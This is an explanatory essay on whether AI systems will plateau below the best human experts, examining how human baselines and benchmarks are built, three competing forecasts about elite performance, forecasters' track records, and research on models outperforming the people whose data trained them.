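# Will AI stop short of the best human experts?

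## What it means to match an expert or an elite expert

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that takes people years of training, such as writing software, answering graduate-level science questions and proving theorems. Researchers track this progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they often compare the AI's score with a human one. Forecasters disagree about where the progress leads. Some expect AI to match strong professionals soon and then stay below the best scientists, engineers and advisers. Others see no human level at which it would naturally stop, and still others think that in many tasks the best people already do about as well as anyone could. Much of the dispute depends on how people use words such as "expert" and "human level", which different studies apply to very different groups of people.

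### Typical, strong and elite performance

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) presents a common scale that grades AI systems by the share of people they outperform. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) A system is "Competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

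A percentile still depends on the comparison group. The 90th percentile of everyone who can write English is far below the 90th percentile of novelists. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it draws better than most people, a much lower bar than drawing better than most illustrators. They rated Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, as "Exceptional" and AlphaZero, a later, unrelated game-playing program from DeepMind, as "Superhuman". They also expected a single system to reach different levels on different tasks. This unevenness recurs throughout the evidence, with systems far above experts on some tasks and below them on similar ones.

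Forecasters who predict a plateau use "strong performance" to mean the level of a competent, experienced professional who is clearly above the median of the field but not among its best. Elite performance is the level of the best few people in the field, which is above the 99th percentile. In a profession of 100,000 people, 1,000 are at or above the 99th percentile, but the debate about whether AI will stop short is about perhaps the top ten or twenty.

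### Ten people and one AI

A human baseline is the human score that researchers compare with the AI's. To get one, they recruit people, give them the tasks, mark their answers and reduce the results to a single number. Any of these steps can change whether the AI or the humans score higher, and how researchers calculate the final number can change it even if the other steps stay the same.

Suppose ten people take a 100-question test. Five are trainees, who score 38, 45, 52, 55 and 62. The other five are experienced specialists, who score 58, 68, 76, 84 and 93. An AI scores 72.

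| Human baseline | Human score | The AI, at 72, is |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 63.1 | 8.9 points ahead |
| Typical specialist (median of the five) | 76 | 4 points behind |
| Best single person | 93 | 21 points behind |
| All ten pooled (a question counts if anyone got it right) | 97, say | 25 points behind |

The headline "AI beats humans" would be accurate only for the top row. The best single person is not necessarily elite, either. If researchers draw ten people at random from a field, the best of them will be, on average, at about the 91st percentile (ten elevenths) of that field. They would need to draw about a hundred people for the best to average the 99th percentile.

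Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, met the same difficulty in 2025 with FrontierMath, its set of very hard original mathematics problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT for about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts. Eight teams had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. They competed for cash prizes and could use the internet but not generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, while OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading system on the benchmark, solved 22%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

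Neither the pooled nor the average human score is quite the right comparison. Pooling gives people eight attempts to the model's one, while the average understates what people can do because no team had a specialist in each of the four advanced fields. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score would be around 20–30% on the contest, and guessed 30–50% on the full benchmark, which had an easier mix of problems. The adjustment behind the second range was shaky, since it predicted that the AI would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but the AI scored 19%.

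Readers can easily mistake a pooled human score for an individual's. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the often-quoted human score of 100% means that at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, at least partly solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says that its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), reports that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts at these puzzles succeeded.

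Reporting the whole spread of human scores would avoid some of this. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) of Google DeepMind propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults and showing where each AI falls among their scores. This helps less with judging elite performance, because a representative sample will contain hardly any leading physicists or surgeons.

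### Time, tools and cost

How well people score depends on the conditions of the test as much as on who takes it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people on questions about pictures. Participants got 67% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second. The paper also reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind, and found that 52 gave no human score and only one mentioned a time limit for the human participants.

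On longer tasks, the amount of time allowed can reverse the result. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the AI. Those agents date from 2024 and the figures are now out of date, but any claim that AI had or had not matched experts on RE-Bench needed to specify the number of hours.

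Comparisons also depend on which tools people are allowed to use. In one medical study in the same review, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of a set of hard published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or asking colleagues, so the gap is weak evidence about how a good specialist would perform in a hospital. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools in such comparisons, but suggest that it depends on what the alternative to the AI would be in real life. They argue that the useful comparison for a self-driving car is a driver with modern safety aids.

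An AI's score also depends on the conditions of the test. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public, none of whom saw the same game twice. The foundation first used the second-best human as its reference, then switched to the median because one lucky run could determine the reference. A score of 100% therefore means matching the median person on every level, counting only people who finished that level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model scored 62.7%, for about $26,000, when it could carry forward only its own written notes. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. The foundation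 had paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers should state how many people took part in a chemistry or biology test, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and the resources they had. Few of the comparisons above would make sense without that information.

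### Why a perfect score cannot settle who is better

Two students who both get full marks may differ greatly in ability, and the exam will not reveal it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the test-taker's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that differs between benchmarks, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. With a slope of 3, for example, capability one unit above the difficulty gives a score of 95%, and two units above gives 99.8%, so the first unit adds 45 points and the second adds fewer than 5.

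Mistakes in the answer key can easily obscure a gap that small. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the official answers in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, have errors. A flawless test-taker would then score about 93.5%, and one who scored higher would have agreed with some of the mistakes.

### Three things that people call a ceiling

For the forecasts, a ceiling is a level at which AI performance stops rising, either permanently or for years, while some humans remain above it. A flat line on a chart may reflect such a ceiling or something else.

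AI may stop short of the best experts because of how developers train it. If a model learns from human examples, or from graders who cannot tell good work from excellent work, more training of the same kind might eventually stop improving it. Such a model would fail at the same problems however often it tried. Something like this happened with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 32 runs of the model on the benchmark. One run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. This limit was found in one model in one set-up, though, and a successor trained differently might not share it.

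An unknown share of the FrontierMath problems that GPT-5 failed in 2025 may have been impossible for anyone to answer correctly because of errors in the problems themselves. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

A task can also limit how well any human or machine can perform. In noughts and crosses, the best possible result is never to lose, and plenty of adults manage that. The gap between the best human performance and the best performance the task allows is the headroom, which in noughts and crosses is zero. Whether the best people are close to the limit in predicting world events is an open question. But such a limit gives elite humans no lasting lead, because AI that reaches it has matched them. A forecast that AI will stay below the best people therefore needs some other reason.

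The line may also be flat only temporarily. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The ARC Prize Foundation expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even once AI could finish the games. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The switch to an easier human reference explains almost none of this, since ARC Prize found that its scoring changes raised results by about half a point. In spring 2026, nobody could have told from the scores whether AI had reached a ceiling or would improve later.

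### Placing AI models on a scale of human groups

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, published by General-Purpose AI Policy Lab on 9 March 2026, is the most direct attempt to say which humans AI has matched. It builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted their curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, which puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI keeps a running version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To add people to the scale, the lab collected human scores from published studies, sorted them into groups and treated each group as another model. It then drew a straight line through the scores of the three leading models at each date to estimate when AI reached each group's level.

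| Group | Capability score | AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (crowd workers and other non-specialists) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (advanced education in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert (doctoral-level specialist or professional) | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer (elite or best recorded result) | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

A committee of domain experts scored 2.97, just above GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, at 2.81. The dates imply that models improve steadily by about 0.8 units a year. Top performers are two units above domain experts, twice the distance between the lower groups, so closing that gap would take nearly two and a half years. The lab gave a 95% range of May 2027 to March 2028 for models to reach top performers. That range doesn't account for uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale, and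 their placement is the weakest part of the exercise.

The top group rests on two scores, both 90%. One is the best player's score on GeoBench, which tests how well people can work out where a photograph was taken, and the other is a three-time gold medallist's score on a set of school competition problems. Neither measures what makes a leading scientist or engineer. Most other groups had two to four scores each, from studies with different time limits, tools and incentives. Even the "domain expert" level varies, with one set of specialists scoring 81% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and another scoring 70%.

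The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab was open about most of this. It had dropped eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI. With them included, the average human rated above the domain expert, which is absurd. A reader objected that average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that its result covers only closed, well-defined test questions, on which real experts working under time limits had scored below the leading models. That seems a fair reading, but it is much narrower than "AI has passed the experts".

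In March the lab still judged elite individual performance to be out of AI's reach. That judgment was soon out of date in mathematics. By August 2026 the essay *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* described some results as plausibly superhuman, such as the disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture, which no human had found.

The lab's sequel, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), appeared around the start of September and replaced the single scale with separate scales for four skills. The leading models were already above every human group on scientific knowledge, which the lab attributed more to breadth of recall than to skill at doing science. The lab expected AI to reach domain experts on abstract puzzles in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. AI was only just reaching the skilled generalist on long tasks that a model must carry out step by step.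 The sequel also moved the medallist down from top performer to domain expert. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups somewhat differently, which shifted the crossing dates by a few months to several years.

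## Three forecasts and the case for each

The predicted dates for AI to match top human performers come from extending a straight line, which alone is no evidence for or against a slowdown near the top. Forecasters fall into three groups, each with its own reasons.

### AI will match strong professionals but not soon the best

The following case combines arguments from Richard Ngo, Thomas Wolf and Toby Ord, though none of them holds all of it.

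1. Ordinary professional work mostly takes hours or days, answers questions that someone else has posed, and uses knowledge that people have written down. AI is already good at such work and is improving.
2. The best people in a field stand out for other reasons. They carry projects through over months or years, they question what the field believes, and they have judgement and trust that come from long experience.
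3. AI developed along current lines will gain these abilities much more slowly, if at all.
4. So AI will match strong professionals in the near term, while the best people stay ahead of it for years.

The point about long projects comes from *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023). Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed measuring AI by how much time the human experts it beats are given. A "one-hour AGI" beats most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have an hour. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs. Long tasks are harder because each step takes a model further from its training data. Training on tasks that last for weeks also takes more computing power and calendar time.

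Ngo then listed what AI would do by the end of 2025, giving each item better than even odds. AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes, and would review papers better than most peer reviewers. The best humans would "still be better (though much slower)" at writing novels, keeping to a plan over several days, making scientific breakthroughs (including new theorems), and doing typical manual work.

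That list of human strengths was about right for its time, but part of it is now out of date. For example, AI has since disproved the general Jacobian conjecture. Long-term planning has remained more of a human strength, judging by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's separate scale for long tasks. Manual work has also remained a human strength. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. There is no agreed test for novels.

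Ngo's prediction about ten-minute tasks looks too optimistic, given how badly every leading model did on the ARC-AGI-3 games in early 2026.

Ngo's list gives the order in which AI would master different kinds of work, without predicting a ceiling. In the comments on the post, Ngo guessed that the length of task AI could manage would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put plans lasting several days six or seven years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, answered that AI would do nearly everything on the list of human strengths by the end of 2027. Ngo also expected any AI that could handle tasks of a given length to be far better than every human at tasks a hundredth as long.

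Another commenter did argue for something like a ceiling. This person had spent a month or two helping to design an unusual kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and had developed their own concepts for thinking about it. They could then say at once what a weaker laser would change, although nothing on the internet described such a device. The commenter argued that language models can never do that month of concept-building without a new kind of algorithm. Ngo replied that the framework already covered the case, because a month of original research is a one-month task. That is consistent with the framework, but it leaves open whether all one-month tasks become possible at about the same time. Summarising a very long book also takes a person a month, and AI might be able to do that much sooner than a month of original research.

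*The Einstein AI model* (2025), by Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, focuses on the ability to question what a field believes. Wolf recalls being a straight-A student and then being shocked to become a mediocre researcher. School had rewarded working out what the examiner wanted, but research needed ideas that were in no book. Wolf argues that AI developers are giving models the same weakness by training and testing them on questions with known answers. Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun, against nearly everything written on the subject. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Wolf thinks that such shifts happen once or twice a year and account for most scientific progress.

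Wolf's examples of geniuses who did badly at school are weaker evidence than they look. Einstein failed the entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic, but he took it at sixteen, about two years younger than usual, and did well in mathematics and physics. The argument about training does not depend on these examples.

Wolf anticipated that critics would cite games and mathematics as counterexamples. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo astonished professionals with move 37 of a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Wolf calls the move a straight-A answer to a question already defined by the rules, and expected AI to produce more elegant proofs than the best mathematicians. For Wolf, the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go, a comparison Wolf repeated in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Much of the argument is therefore consistent with the mathematical results of 2026.

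They do count against one part of it. In 2025 Wolf wrote that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. In 2026 AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, by linking two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. Wolf's test for a breakthrough in mathematics required both such a connection and a new area of research growing out of it, so AI had met half of the test. Most elite scientists fail this test. If only one or two people a year pass it, AI could overtake nearly all the leading researchers in a field and Wolf would still be right.

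Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a different argument in a July 2026 interview. He assumes for the sake of argument that a company could train an AI of any intelligence inside a data centre. It would then be like a brilliant new graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but would not be appointed to run Apple. A chief executive needs to know the company's culture and have its people's trust. A senior partner at a law firm has lived through conflicts, mistakes and several business cycles, and some of those events come only once a decade. Ord estimates that AI would reach senior-level competence between six months and 20 years after superintelligence, depending on the job.

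Ord accepts that AIs could shorten the delay by pooling experience across many copies, learning more than people do from each example, practising in simulations, or training on new data from workplaces. But however many copies there are, they cannot experience an event before it happens.

Pooling helps more with some kinds of event than with others. Suppose a firm has a certain kind of crisis once every ten years, and copies of one AI work in 10,000 firms. Together the copies see about 1,000 such crises a year, while an executive sees three in a thirty-year career. This assumes that firms let the developer train on their private affairs, which many will refuse. Pooling helps much less with a recession, because it reaches all 10,000 firms at once and the copies get many views of a single event. But human experts have also seen few recessions, and AI can read what they wrote about them. Ord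 also points out that AI will create business conditions with no precedent. Those conditions will make an executive's thirty years of experience less valuable too, which weakens this argument for a lasting human lead.

Trust may be the human advantage that lasts longest, because clients and boards trust particular people for reasons beyond skill. An adviser who keeps a client for those reasons is not necessarily better at the job than the AI.

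Ord's own median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress is 2038, but his 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred.

### The human elite is no natural stopping point

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, set out the basic argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). With more recent claims about AI research added, the argument has five steps.

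1. All human brains share nearly the same design. The difference between an average person and a genius is therefore small beside the differences that other designs could produce.
2. AI does not have the limits that hold brains back, such as the size of the skull, the slowness of nerve cells and the length of a life.
3. So nothing in particular makes progress difficult at the level of the best humans.
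4. AI is improving quickly, and it has begun to speed up its own development.
5. So AI that matches strong professionals will pass the best people soon afterwards.

The first step is sound as biology, but it does not follow that the gap in performance is small. Two nearly identical brains can differ enormously in the mathematics they produce. How wide the human range looks depends on the scale, and chess has a good one. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent should score

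1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A casual player might have a rating of 1,000, the best humans have passed 2,800, and the top programs are at about 3,600, although programs and people mostly play in separate pools. The best program should score about 99% against the best human. Even so, the distance from the casual player to the best human is more than twice the distance from there to the program. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, with its wide gap below top performers, gives a similar picture for test questions.

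In some games, AI has also taken decades to cross the range of human skill, which is a long time for a range that is supposed to be narrow. The research group AI Impacts found that chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to above the best players, and Go programs took more than 30.

The dispute is about the distance between strong and elite human performance, so the last part of the crossing matters more here. Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, reached master strength in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The best humans stayed ahead for those 14 years even though programs kept improving. The same stretch took months in Go. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against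 itself and within days "blasted through the human level", as Ord put it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global problems.

Chess doesn't fully support either side. Computers' progress didn't naturally stop at the level of elite players, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom would expect, but those players kept a lead for more than a decade, as the first group predicts for the professions.

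Games are a poor guide to professional work in some ways. The rules of Go decide who has won, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each result without a person judging it. A company cannot repeat a merger millions of times, and it takes years to tell whether a merger was a good idea. The histories also have a selection problem. Researchers can only measure crossing times for tasks on which AI has finished crossing, so the average leaves out any task on which AI remains below the elite.

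Games may also make AI progress look slower than it now is. Chess programmers in the 1960s were few and had to wait decades for fast enough computers. Developers today spend vastly more and build general systems that can improve at many tasks at once. Chess is therefore better evidence that AI can surpass elite humans than of how long that will take.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, expects AI to surpass the best human experts very soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually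 all tasks, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The forecast relies mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

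| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
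| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste here means skill at choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. The last row implies that AI would cross the human range very quickly. In the typical run, AI's research taste matches a median researcher's in September 2026, and five months later AI is worth more than a team of the world's best researchers. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a slower pace in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

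The rows agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of them draw on METR's estimate or on reports from inside one company. The full model had also made a bad forecast less than three months earlier, when even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

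The more serious difficulty is the step from the first milestone to the second. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings but points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. Someone who thinks AI will run short of data in law, medicine or management can accept every number in the table and still doubt that AI will soon beat the best experts in those fields. A superhuman AI researcher might find ways to learn from less data, but it might also find that the data don't exist until somebody does the work that produces them.

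Other well-informed people put the chances somewhat lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. According to Patel, Erdil sees about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A 20% chance is still high for an event that would settle the question within three years.

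### In many tasks, trained people are already near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the way the other two groups frame the question. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that society should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. The essay includes their argument about human limits.

1. Biology does not fix what people can do. Human ability comes largely from tools, training and organisation, and AI is one of the tools.
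2. A fair comparison therefore sets AI against trained people, often in teams, who have good tools.
3. Many tasks have an irreducible error, a share of mistakes that nobody can avoid with the information available.
4. Chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation. Most real-world tasks do not, and simple tools let trained people get nearly everything there is to get.
5. So there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which AI can leave such people far behind.

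The third premise has an exact form for predictions. Suppose that the available information makes rain tomorrow p likely and a forecaster says q. If the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happens (1 for rain, 0 for none), the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster's skill. When p is 70%, someone who says 60% has an average penalty of 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and still have an average penalty of 0.21, so no amount of intelligence can lower it further.

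Better information can lower this error floor, however. With a new satellite, a 70% chance of rain on a given day might become 95% or 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, saying that the irreducible error changes as data and training improve, but they argue that people with tools can use the better data too. They have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

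Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, replied that evolution never selected people for achieving the best possible score in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he was arguing against a biological idea of ability that they had already rejected. Their answer is fair but leaves room for Alexander's doubt, because showing that tools raise human performance does not show that people with tools are near the limit.

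The history of protein structure prediction suggests that experts can plateau well below what is possible. For about a decade, specialist teams with powerful software averaged around 40 points out of 100 on the hardest proteins in a regular international contest. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90. The data had allowed much better predictions than experts with years of training and good tools were making, although an observer in 2016 could reasonably have concluded that the remaining error was irreducible.

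The second premise also depends on which tools people may use. If they may use any AI, then AI can never be far ahead of "people with tools", because they can copy its answer. The comparison is evidence about human skill only if people improve on what the AI would do alone. In chess, for some years after 1997, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone. By the mid-2010s, the human partner no longer helped.

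Of the three positions, this one depends least on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep rising quickly, because companies and institutions take time to change.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Forecasters have made large errors about AI in both directions. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes a contest in which all the participants misjudged that progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI experts said 8.6% on average, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting other events, said 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

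Forecasters also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the best score was 2% when people first gave their predictions for the end of 2025. Before the end of 2024, OpenAI reported 24% for its o3 model, already above the median prediction. That score calls for some caution because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and could see all but 50 of its problems and solutions.

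In programming, by contrast, progress was slower than forecast. AI 2027 predicted that AI would solve 85% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the middle of 2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In the same review, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. The Planned Obsolescence blog's predictions for 2025, registered in advance, were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

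Predictions that AI would beat the best humans have often been too early. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. The software developer Victor Taelin also wrongly predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would prove theorems in a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs) as competently as Taelin, and offered to bet up to 100,000 on it.

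Over a wider range of topics, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This record is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, because a forecaster who makes only safe predictions can get nearly all of them right.

The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved back and forth. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. The much shorter forecast followed in November. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but a group that has just made such a large change could easily make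 another.

Forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so readers cannot correct one by adding or subtracting a few years. The errors are also large relative to the disagreement. A two-year error matters a great deal to a forecast that the elite will keep its lead until 2028, though it hardly affects a prediction of a permanent ceiling. Most of the graded questions concern benchmark scores, which provide little evidence about whether AI will beat the ten or twenty best people in a profession.

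### The claims on which they part

All three groups can accept that AI will soon do much of what strong professionals do. They disagree about what happens next, and the disagreement comes down to five testable claims.

1. **Training on human work keeps AI near the level of the people it learns from.** The first group needs something like this for any work where AI cannot learn from clear results. The second denies it and points to AlphaGo Zero.
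2. **Speed and repeated attempts cannot replace talent.** If a thousand quick attempts by a strong AI are worth one by an elite expert, AI can overtake the elite without matching its skill at each attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor think that this works in chess and in few other places.
3. **Choosing good questions is a separate ability from answering them.** Wolf says that current training does not produce it. The AI Futures Project treats research taste as one more quantity that rises as AI improves, and its early dates depend on that.
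4. **Expertise in work that is hard to check takes years of real events to acquire.** This is Ord's argument about executives and law partners, and it is also where Tadepalli's doubt applies. If an AI that is superhuman at research can learn such work from little data, most of the first group's case outside science goes with it.
5. **The best people leave little room above them.** Narayanan and Kapoor hold this for many tasks, and the second group for few. Where it is true, AI can match the elite but not go far beyond it.

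## Can a system trained on human work beat the best humans?

A language model learns by imitating the writing of a great many people, and imitation is only the first stage of its training. Both facts weaken the argument that training on human work keeps AI near human level. The argument is that a perfect imitation of a chess player would repeat that player's mistakes, so it could equal the player but never do better.

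### Outvoting the people in the training data

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token in a human text, and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more likely. With enough text, the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. If 40% of players in some chess position move the rook, 35% move a bishop and 25% move the queen, a well-trained model gives the rook move a probability of 40%, the bishop move 35% and the queen move 25%.

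A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how the model chooses among the possible moves. The software raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and the model moves the rook 40% of the time. At 0.25 it does so about 58% of the time, and near zero it almost always does.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a low temperature lets a model beat everyone it learned from. They assume that k experts contribute equally to the training data, and that every answer has a reward, such as the chance of winning after a chess move. If expert i gives answer y to input x with probability fᵢ(y|x), a perfectly trained model gives it with the average probability:

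f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

At a temperature of 1, the model's expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot exceed the highest number in it. To this extent the imitation argument is correct. Near zero, however, the model always gives the answer that the experts together favour most, which amounts to a majority vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that the model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, the vote does:

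R(vote) > max R(fᵢ)

Here R is the average reward. A vote can easily meet this condition. If eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time, more often than any single judge. If the judges all err together, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Voting can even do harm. On questions where a common misconception leaves each judge only 40% likely to be right, and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

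The vote also has to beat the best expert. An expert who is right 90% of the time is far more accurate than these eleven judges, and it would take a vote of about forty such judges to match that expert, assuming their errors are still independent.

To test the theorem, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on lists of moves from games on Lichess, a free chess website, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each model then played the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the first two reached a rating of around 1,500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not surpass the best players in its data.

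Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders, and that they do not all blunder in the same positions.

The third model probably failed because its training games lacked variety. In positions common enough to compare, the moves varied less when the data included stronger players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the difference between a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one. If that is right, players near 1,500 share the same gaps in knowledge, and a vote among them cannot fill those gaps. The explanation is tentative because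 the comparison had to leave out most middlegame positions, which occur only once in the data.

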